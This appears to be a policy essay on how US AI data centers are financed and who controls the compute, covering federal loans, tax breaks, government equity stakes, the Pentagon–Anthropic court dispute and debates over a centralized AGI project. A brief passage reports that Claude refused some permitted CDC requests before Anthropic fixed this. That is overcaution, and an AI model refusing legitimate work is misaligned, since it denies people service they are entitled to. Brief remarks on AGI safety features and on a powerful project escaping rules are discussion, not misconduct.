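Although the White House ruled out a backstop for AI companies, the Energy Department lends heavily to the utilities that supply them. In February 2026 it closed $26.5 billion of loans to two Southern Company subsidiaries, according to *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026). Georgia Power gets $22.4 billion and Alabama Power gets the rest. Latitude Media reported that the money will help both utilities prepare their grids for data centers and new factories.

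The Department of Energy expects the loans to save Southern more than $300 million a year by lowering its interest rate about 1.1 percentage points. It also says the loans will help "build or upgrade" over 16 GW, but only 5 GW of that is new gas generation. Another 6 GW is nuclear capacity, some of it at existing plants whose licences will be extended. Still, the new gas generation alone could power nearly two campuses the size of Microsoft's Fairwater.

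Southern is a fairly safe borrower because it can recover approved costs from its customers' bills. It could therefore probably have borrowed much of the money privately, so the loans may do more to lower the price of power than to increase its supply. The department's lending director, Greg Beard, said staff would review each project to make sure it lowers costs for ratepayers, including projects for hyperscalers' data centers (Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*).

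Other loans went to projects that private lenders might have found harder to finance. The department agreed to lend up to $1.9 billion to restart the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa (Department of Energy). In June it made a conditional commitment of $17.5 billion for parts that take a long time to make, for use in ten large reactors. Each pair of reactors could get a loan averaging $3.5 billion, but only after Westinghouse and its partner had put in $500 million each, according to Power Magazine's *World’s Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*.

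The lending office has more than $289 billion of unused authority, nearly three times the hypothetical guarantee above, but the 2025 tax and budget law added only $1 billion to cover expected losses and administration (Power Magazine). At an expected loss of 5%, $1 billion supports at most $20 billion of loans. To use the rest, the office needs very safe borrowers, borrowers who pay the expected loss themselves, or more money from Congress. It can issue guarantees only until 30 September 2028.

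Borrowers also face political risk. The current administration has cancelled, restructured or started revising more than $83 billion of the $104 billion in Biden-era loan obligations it reviewed. A company planning a campus that opens in 2030 may not want to depend on a conditional promise from an office whose priorities could change again.

#### Building on federal sites

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It asked companies for proposals at three of them that September, leaving Paducah for later (Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025)).

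In July 2026, the government chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River for a 1 GW data center with its own power plant, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). The government had named the site a year earlier but had not yet signed a lease. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the data center would cost about $41 billion, excluding the power plant, and Amentum or its partners would have to raise that money.

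Land is a small part of the cost of a campus, so cheap land by itself should not change a developer's plans much. A federal site is more useful if it already has strong grid connections, security and room for a power plant. Some federal sites have a long nuclear history, and the government could end up paying for clean-up, or for roads that a failed tenant no longer needs.

### Tax relief

The 2025 law permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. Servers, networking gear and cooling systems all qualify, according to Quartz. Without this rule, a company would spread the deductions over several years. Deducting the full cost at once lets the company keep its cash for longer, though it pays the same total tax.

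Immediately deducting the $68 billion of equipment in a $100 billion campus cuts the first year's tax bill by $14.3 billion at the 21% corporate rate. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same total, at $2.9 billion a year. At a 5% interest rate, the early deduction is therefore worth only about $1.3 billion in today's money. The Treasury still has to borrow the difference in the meantime, and a company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing part of its tax.

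In 2025, faster write-offs saved Microsoft close to $12 billion and Amazon $6.5 billion (The American Prospect, 2026). Meta saved $5 billion, according to ITEP, a research group that campaigns against corporate tax breaks. Together, the three companies saved more than four times the $5 billion that federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission, although some of the savings came from warehouses and other investments unrelated to AI.

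Gardner reaches a larger figure in *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes* by counting all the federal tax breaks of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla in 2025. The four companies paid 4.9% of their American profits in federal income tax, compared with the standard rate of 21%. The $51 billion includes relief for research and other items, so it greatly overstates what the government gave up for data centers.

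Tax relief is quick and predictable because companies do not have to apply to an agency or wait for an appropriation. It is also hard to target. Alphabet would get the deduction for chips it had already decided to buy. A developer with no taxable profit, such as OpenAI in 2025, would get no immediate benefit unless it rented from a company that could use the deduction and passed on some of the saving.

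States also offer their own tax relief to compete for data centers. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax and cuts their property tax by 50% or 75% for ten years (Bloomberg's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers*). At the state's 6.25% sales tax rate, the exemption would save $350 million on the equipment for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus. Much of this relief probably affects which state gets a campus more than whether anyone builds it.

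### The government as a shareholder

On 22 August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million new shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, a stake of 9.9%. It paid with $8.9 billion that Intel had been awarded but not yet received: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip factories, and $3.2 billion for secure military chips. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat. The government also received a warrant for another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its contract chipmaking business falls below 51%.

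Taxpayers have done well out of the exchange so far. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the shares at about $61 billion at their peak in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is 2.7 times the $8.9 billion exchanged for them. But the gain is unrealized, and selling such a large block could push the price down.

The government also gave up its rights to share profits from $2.2 billion of earlier grants and to take the money back in some circumstances. The deal gave Intel no money beyond what it had already been promised. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel the following month, but nobody can tell how much the federal stake influenced that decision.

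Court papers show that a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and told the company that rejection would have consequences he could not predict. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Intel shareholder is suing the board and the department, and that a judge will hear the case on 10 December. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Some companies may be less willing to apply for a grant if they expect such demands after winning one.

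Similar ideas have been raised for AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump planned to discuss with AI companies how Americans might own part of them, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half (Stan, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, 2026). No legal mechanism for this existed. By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

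OpenAI has proposed donating up to 5% of its shares to a public wealth fund, without using taxpayer money (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. The donation would not pay for data centers, but it would give the public some of OpenAI's gains. It would also give the government a financial reason to keep OpenAI's share price high, which could make a later rescue more likely.

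### The government as a customer

A purchase commitment works like the contract between OpenAI and Oracle, but with a federal agency as the customer. At that contract's price of about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, renting 1 GW for five years would cost $67 billion. A lender might trust the agency more than it trusts OpenAI, as long as the agency could not easily cancel the contract.

That condition is hard to meet because most civilian contracts are limited to five years, which is roughly as long as the chips last but shorter than the life of the buildings.

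The government at least gets computing for its money, whether or not the builder makes a profit. Its main risk is paying too much. If it fixed the price for five years, it would still be paying the original price after the chips were outdated. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring upgrades or by lowering the price each year.

A commitment can also help suppliers further up the chain. In July 2025 the Pentagon promised MP Materials, an American rare earths producer, a minimum price for ten years. For AI, Lehane proposed that the government buy and store copper, aluminum, rare earths and chip materials in a national reserve, which would give producers a more dependable market. If a shortage of parts is holding back construction, a dependable order for those parts could help more than another loan to a data center owner.

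### Who takes the losses and who keeps the gains

Advocates of public support can argue that it requires less government money than public ownership. A state-owned campus might need $100 billion of budget authority, whereas a guarantee for the same amount with a 5% expected loss needs $5 billion and lets companies build at their usual speed. Lehane similarly argues that the tax credit would reduce the risk of early investment and attract private capital.

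The ratio of private to public money exaggerates the effect of public support, because companies would have built some of the campuses anyway. Alphabet, for example, does not need a federal guarantee to buy chips. While chips are scarce, cheaper loans may also displace other buyers, much as a government purchase would. Support for power lines, transformers and generation seems more likely to add capacity, because shortages of these are part of what is delaying data centers.

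Warren objects that a backstop would leave taxpayers carrying the risk while executives and investors kept the profits. She describes a pattern in which companies take on debt, make risky bets and then expect a public rescue to protect the economy. She calls guarantees and tax credits important tools for supporting industries and jobs, but asked the White House how it would make sure that taxpayers shared the benefits of any backstop.

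The terms of a guarantee could resolve much of this objection. In the example below, a $100 billion campus fails and sells for $45 billion.

| | Generous terms | Stricter terms |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' investment | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Debt | $90 billion | $70 billion |
| Share of lenders' losses the government covers | 100% | 80% |
| Owners lose | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Lenders lose | Nothing | $5 billion |
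| Government loses, before fees | $45 billion | $20 billion |

The stricter terms cut the public loss by more than half. They also give lenders a reason to check the project, since lenders would lose money too. The government could reduce its risk further by requiring the borrower to repay the debt on the chips before the chips became obsolete, and by barring dividends until then.

The borrower can also pay for its own expected loss. Federal rules already allow this for some railroad loans through a "credit risk premium" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Credit reform*). To remove the subsidy, the premium would have to reflect the fair-value cost, which is roughly $15 billion in the earlier example, instead of $5 billion.

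The government could ask for warrants to share the gains, as it did when it guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1980. Chrysler recovered and repaid the loans early, and the Treasury sold its warrants in 1983 for about $311 million. Warrants are worth little if a company fails, so they cannot cover the loss on that company's loan. But if the government backs several companies, gains on warrants from those that succeed could help cover losses on loans to those that fail.

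Tax relief would need different terms because it usually comes without a contract. Congress could limit a credit to projects that add their own power supply, cap its total cost, and take the money back if the owner closed the site early. These rules would make the credit slower and more complicated, and companies would spend some of the money proving that they qualified.

A company that can meet all these terms may not need the government's help. If it has $30 billion of its own to invest and can pay the full market price for the guarantee, private lenders might well finance it without one, or a supplier such as Nvidia might guarantee its debts to win the sale. Federal help on strict terms would then matter mainly for projects that are too large or take too long for private lenders, such as new reactors and long transmission lines.

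## Who controls the compute under each way of paying

Whoever pays for a cluster does not necessarily control what runs on it. A pension fund can lend billions of dollars to a data center without ever seeing what it runs, and the US Energy Department owns supercomputers that contractors operate. A government has the most control over a cluster when it owns the machines, but it may still need a company's permission to run that company's AI model on them. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went to court over such permissions.

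### Six rights over a cluster

Control of a cluster consists of several rights, often held by different parties. The owner has title to the buildings or chips and can sell them. The operator installs, cools, repairs and schedules the machines. Other rights include deciding who may use the machines and for what, shutting them off, and seeing what is running on them. A lender may also have the right to take the site if the borrower stops paying.

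| Right | Hyperscaler's own site | Leased site held by a special-purpose vehicle | State-owned site run by a contractor | Subsidized private site | Private site with the government as main customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Hyperscaler | Vehicle owns the buildings, and the tenant usually owns the chips | State | Company | Company |
| Operation | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Contractor, under state direction | Company | Company, to the contract's standards |
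| Choice of users and uses | Hyperscaler, then its cloud customers within its terms | Tenant | State, partly through the contractor | Company | Agency for the capacity it rents, within the supplier's terms |
| Shutting down | Hyperscaler | Tenant | State or contractor | Company | Company (the agency can only stop using it) |
| Seeing what runs | Customers see their own work, and the hyperscaler sees mostly power use and traffic | Tenant | State and contractor | Company, plus anyone it must report to | Agency sees its own work |
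| Taking the site after a default | Creditors, usually through a bankruptcy court | The vehicle's lenders take the buildings | Nobody, if the state borrowed nothing against it | Lenders, or the state if it has paid out on a guarantee | Lenders |

These are typical arrangements, and a contract can change most of them. A government that subsidizes a company can ask for almost any right in return, but it usually asks for a few narrow ones. Companies that took grants under the CHIPS Act, for example, had to limit their expansion of chipmaking in China for ten years. Those limits gave officials no general say over which chips the American factories would make. A tax deduction usually gives the government even less control, because the company only has to show that it bought the right kind of equipment.

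A supercomputer's location is also a poor guide to who controls it. Pilz and colleagues point out that many AI supercomputers can be used remotely through the cloud, so their users may be in another country.

The table leaves out the government's power to make laws, which applies to all five kinds of site. Congress could require inspections or emergency shutdowns at a private campus without paying for any of it.

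### A tenant that stops paying

Suppose a developer rents a campus to an AI company for 20 years at $2.5 billion a year, and the company goes bankrupt after four. US bankruptcy law immediately stops most creditors from seizing the company's property or cancelling its contracts. The company has 120 days to decide whether to keep the lease, and the court can extend this to 210. During that time it has to pay the rent as it falls due, but it stays in the buildings and may still choose what runs on the campus.

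If the company gives up the lease, the landlord gets the buildings back but cannot claim all of the remaining $40 billion of rent. The law limits the claim to the greater of one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to a maximum of three years. Here, 15% of 16 years is 2.4 years, so the landlord can claim $6 billion, plus any rent already overdue. It may receive only part of that, because other creditors also have claims.

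The limit does not protect a guarantor that is still solvent. This is one reason a guarantee from a company like Nvidia, which backs part of OpenAI's Ohio lease, can be worth much more to lenders than the tenant's own promise.

The landlord's position also depends on who owns the chips. Hyperion's financing covers only the buildings, so if Meta left, the lenders would have a powered and cooled campus with no computers in it. At Abilene, Oracle owns the computers that OpenAI uses. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle could eventually rent them to someone else, though in a bankruptcy it would generally have to wait for the court. OpenAI would leave with neither the buildings nor the chips, even though its payments would have helped finance the site. It would keep its models and could run them elsewhere if it found a supplier willing to trust it.

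### A lender with chips that few firms can use

A loan secured on the chips gives a lender more legal power. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules that the states have adopted, a lender can take equipment after a default if it can do so without breaching the peace. It can also disable the equipment and sell it where it stands. In principle, a bank could shut down a leading AI developer's machines, although it would need a court's permission if the developer had filed for bankruptcy.

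Moving the racks to another site would rarely make financial sense. For Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, the new site would need a building with the right cooling and 167 MW of spare power. Companies that have such a building have probably ordered chips for it already. US export controls also shut out most Chinese buyers unless they can get a licence. The remaining buyers are mostly cloud companies, AI developers and governments.

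At the price Oracle charges OpenAI, those racks would earn about $2.2 billion a year. Each month in storage would cost about $180 million in lost rent, and newer chips would meanwhile make the racks less valuable.

Lenders can take security over the whole business, including the buildings, the power contract, the customer contracts and the shares of the company that owns the site, so that after a default they can take the shares and keep the campus running. They would still need an experienced operator, and if only two or three firms could do the job, those firms could ask for a high fee to run the campus or a low price to buy it. The lender might own the business while the same engineers ran the machines for the same customers.

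A government that guarantees a loan could be in the same position. If it repays the lenders, it normally takes over their claim on the assets and may end up owning a cluster it never planned to run. How much it recovers depends on the terms. The solar manufacturer Solyndra failed in 2011 with a $535 million federal loan guarantee. The Energy Department had agreed earlier that year to let new private investors recover their money first, and taxpayers got back very little.

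### State laboratories run by contractors

The Energy Department owns the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but a contractor runs it. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle, has managed the laboratory since 2000. Contractors run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories. The department pays their costs plus a fee, sets their missions and oversees their work.

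The Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories jointly award about 60% of Frontier's computing time through a competition judged mainly on scientific merit. The Department of Energy awards roughly another 20% through a separate competition, and Oak Ridge's leaders control the rest. The department could change these shares, but it leaves many individual choices to outside reviewers and the contractor that runs Oak Ridge.

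State ownership matters most when the owner and the operator are in dispute. The department can hire a new contractor and keep the buildings, the machines and most of the staff. It did this at Los Alamos in 2006, after years of security and management problems, when it replaced the University of California with a consortium, although the break was only partial because the university was a member. A cloud customer in dispute with its supplier has to move its work elsewhere, and other suppliers may have no spare capacity.

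A government-owned AI cluster would be harder to run through a contractor than a weapons laboratory is. Most of the firms with experience of gigawatt AI campuses are hyperscalers or AI developers, so the operator would probably sell competing products, unlike the universities and engineering firms that manage the laboratories. The contract would have to specify whether the operator could use what it learned in its own products and who could copy the models trained there. The government would also need enough experts of its own to notice if the operator broke those rules.

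Who owns the compute also doesn't determine whether the AI will be safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government directly controls AGI development, and still identifies four priorities and seven safety features for reducing the risks. One priority is to keep assessing how difficult it is to make the AI behave as intended.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

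The Pentagon was a customer of Anthropic and owned no part of it. Their dispute was about a model, but the same questions about control would arise if a government rented a cluster.

#### A limit in the contract

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

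Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits. Once it had supplied a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not change the model, shut it off or read what users typed. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before anyone used it in operations. The Pentagon therefore already had most of the practical control, but it lacked legal permission for certain uses.

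In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

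On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on non-military work.

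#### Two laws and two rulings

Two courts reviewed the case because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court ruled on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond the law it invoked, which covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system.

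By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept hidden access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, leaving "trust" as the only objection specific to Anthropic. The court doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official had told Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Several agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

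The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a different result on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude, and said the decision came after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) likewise attributes the designation to refused contract terms rather than speech.

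The vote was two to one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed how unpredictable AI models are and suggested that the government's distrust of a supplier could be reason enough to see a risk. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing and later dissented.

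Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks the August ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

Critics of the September ruling worry about its effect on other suppliers. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling because it widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

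On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

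#### What a government can get as a customer

A government can always look for another supplier. Neither side in the California case disputed this, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many suppliers to choose from. A government can also demand that every bidder allow all lawful uses, but if none agrees, it cannot get that right through a purchase alone.

While the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can also exclude a supplier from its systems after a dispute over terms. That gives it much more bargaining power than its spending alone would. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, while its 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million. The California court's August ruling limits this power. The court found that the law Hegseth used in that case did not let him order contractors to stop unrelated business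 with Anthropic or keep the company out of other agencies.

Thayer's concern is strongest for future models. A deployed version of Claude stays the same, but the Pentagon will eventually want a better one, which only Anthropic can supply. Testing can show whether the new model behaves differently, but it does not ensure that Anthropic will deliver one.

Some limits are also built into the model. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A customer with only a finished copy of the model might have had to fix it alone.

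The same usage policy would have applied to Claude on the Pentagon's own chips, so owning the cluster would not have prevented this dispute. To avoid it, the Pentagon would have needed a broader licence or a model of its own.

Paying to develop a model could help with that. Under standard Pentagon contract terms, the government receives unlimited rights in software developed entirely at its expense. If the software was developed with both public and private money, the government can use it for government purposes, usually for five years, and then gets unlimited rights. It receives much narrower rights in privately funded software, and normally buys commercial products under the seller's usual licence. It is not settled how these categories apply to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so a national AI project would need to cover them explicitly in its contracts.

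### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president some control over private production without public ownership. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them.

The Defense Production Act is best known for letting the government put its orders first. When an agency places a "rated" order, the company generally has to accept it and deliver it ahead of other customers' orders if the schedules conflict. A company that willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and a responsible person can be imprisoned for up to a year. The act also protects the company from owing damages to a customer whose order it delayed to comply.

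The agency would still have to pay for the computing it orders. At Oracle's price to OpenAI, 100 MW for six months would come to about $650 million, which Congress would have to appropriate. An order like this gives the government priority over other customers, which could be valuable when every large cluster is full, but the government would not own the machines.

The government can also use the act to learn what companies are doing. In October 2023, President Biden used it to require reports from companies that trained very large models or owned clusters above a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at about 2 × 10²⁰, would have exceeded that threshold. A reporting rule like this costs the government almost nothing compared with a cluster, but the next president can easily cancel it, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's order in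 January 2025.

The Defense Production Act has not allowed the government to seize property since its requisition power expired in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Military Selective Service Act separately lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses certain military orders. That law requires fair compensation and would be difficult to apply to a cloud company.

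#### How far the act reaches

Allocation is the least certain power. The act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defense, a phrase that could be read to cover data centers. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

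If courts accepted a broad reading, a president might be able to combine private clusters for one large training run. Berg and Ho's fastest national project would need this kind of control over private machines. The companies would almost certainly sue, and could argue that Congress never clearly authorised something so large and that taking over their clusters for months, even if legal, would require compensation under the Constitution.

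In the dispute over Hegseth's threat to Anthropic, a court might treat the two prohibitions as ordinary contract terms and order Anthropic to supply the same model without them. But the Commerce Department's rules for rated orders generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could say that it has never sold a model for unrestricted military use. The government could answer that the rules also let the Commerce Department require a company to accept such an order.

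An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would go further, because Anthropic would have to make something new. Anthropic would probably also argue that the government was forcing it to produce speech it disagreed with.

Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead, so neither ruling decided these questions. But the California court treated his threat to invoke the act as evidence against him, because invoking it would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, and days later he declared the company a danger to national security.

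### Arguments about state control

Several writers have argued for or against state control of advanced AI. They disagree more about danger, competition and trust in government than about money. Most of their proposals would need new laws whether the government or private investors paid for the chips.

#### The chain of command

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that democracies keep such weapons under public control. He writes that constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, whereas the special governance arrangements at AI companies failed their first test. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leading officials, and considers modest programmes, such as public computing for academics, beside the point.

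Public money alone would not create this chain of command. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to do much of the work and admits this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. Companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but never possess a finished one. An AI project would need contracts or laws about who could order a training run, who could hold a copy of the model, and whether its researchers could leave to work elsewhere. Congress could attach these conditions to its funding, but a company that can raise $200 billion a year privately might refuse the money.

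Gibbons shares Aschenbrenner's concern about leaving such decisions to individual chief executives. But she points out that the nuclear model also relies on one person, because the American president alone can order a launch. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on first use for this reason. If the president replaced the chief executive, one person would still be in charge. She also notes that AI usually causes harm differently, after a company releases a model and someone else misuses it.

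Her argument about sole authority applies whether taxpayers or investors pay for the cluster. In either case, a law could require several people to approve dangerous steps. Aschenbrenner could reply that Congress and the courts restrain a president far better than a company's board restrains its chief executive. The Anthropic case gives him mixed support, since one court ruled against the administration while another deferred to it on national security.

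Like nuclear weapons, the largest AI clusters need rare equipment and enormous amounts of power, so they are easier for governments to find than most software. That makes them more practical to regulate, even without government ownership.

#### Taking companies without paying

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes that the government use the Defense Production Act to nationalize the AI companies without compensating their owners. He considers nationalization a question of sovereignty because a few wealthy people control a technology that he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. He notes that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

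The act is a poor tool for this because it doesn't authorize seizures. Congress could pass a new nationalization law, but the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. At the $850 billion valuation reported in mid-2026, paying OpenAI's owners would cost about as much as the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure for the year. Ackerman acknowledges that France made huge payments when it nationalized companies in the 1980s, but he doesn't want to copy that.

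Nationalizing OpenAI would also give the government few computers, because OpenAI rents nearly all its capacity. The government would get the models, some shares in other companies, and responsibility for OpenAI's leases. It would have to keep paying Oracle and SB Energy, take over their sites too, or move the models to its own machines.

Ackerman's argument about danger is harder to dismiss. If a technology has even a small chance of killing everyone, it is strange to let its owners alone decide whether to continue. But this mainly supports giving the public the power to inspect and stop the work. Congress could create that power without taking ownership, and much sooner than it could finish a legal fight over compensation.

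#### Keeping the government out

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer opposes outright public ownership and what he considers softer forms of it, such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, because companies try many and customers reject most. If the government partly owned AI systems, officials would instead have to choose which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

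Public investment can bring political pressure, as Thierer argues, but how much control the government gets depends on the terms. The federal stake in Intel came without a board seat, and a similar stake in an AI company would give the government few of the six rights. A contract for most of a company's computing could give the government far more influence, even if it owned no shares.

The Anthropic dispute supports Thierer's worry about officials using economic pressure to change what a company builds. But the government owned none of Anthropic, so a ban on public ownership would not have prevented the pressure. Legal limits on retaliation would help more, and the courts are still deciding how strong those limits are.

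Thierer's description of a market may also not fit the largest clusters well. Many firms can write AI software, but the five hyperscalers hold most of the world's AI compute. A public cluster open to small developers might increase competition. Thierer could reasonably answer that officials would then decide which developers could use it.

#### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, finds it very unclear whether combining the West's AGI efforts into one project would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralizing would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate too much power.

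A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose its mistakes or the incentive to offer a better service. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several projects would, which might make a coup easier. Designers could add checks, such as requiring the project to give competing companies access to the basic model it trains. Forethought worries that a very powerful project could later ignore such rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep its customers to survive.

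Centralizing might also fail to deliver its main benefits. It could reduce racing between American companies but provoke China to move faster. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more attractive target for spies.

Forethought does not think rising costs have to lead to a single project. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government can also be deeply involved in several projects through defense contracts and partnerships.

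A publicly funded cluster would therefore not by itself create the single project Forethought fears. If private companies kept their own clusters, the government would be one more competitor. Creating a single project would require a merger, a ban on rivals or control over nearly all the chips. While chips are scarce, government purchases could reduce companies' share, but companies would still have most of the chips at the budgets Congress might realistically approve.

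Supporters of a single project can reply that every extra project is another chance for something to go badly wrong. If each project had an independent 5% chance of building a dangerous system, one project would carry a 5% risk and four would carry about 19%. In practice the risks would not be fully independent, since the companies use similar methods and copy one another, and competition might raise or lower the risk of each project. Forethought also accepts that it could be wrong if only a single project could be secured against theft. Aschenbrenner thinks that is the case, and if he is right, who pays matters less than whether a government can persuade or compel its companies to work together.
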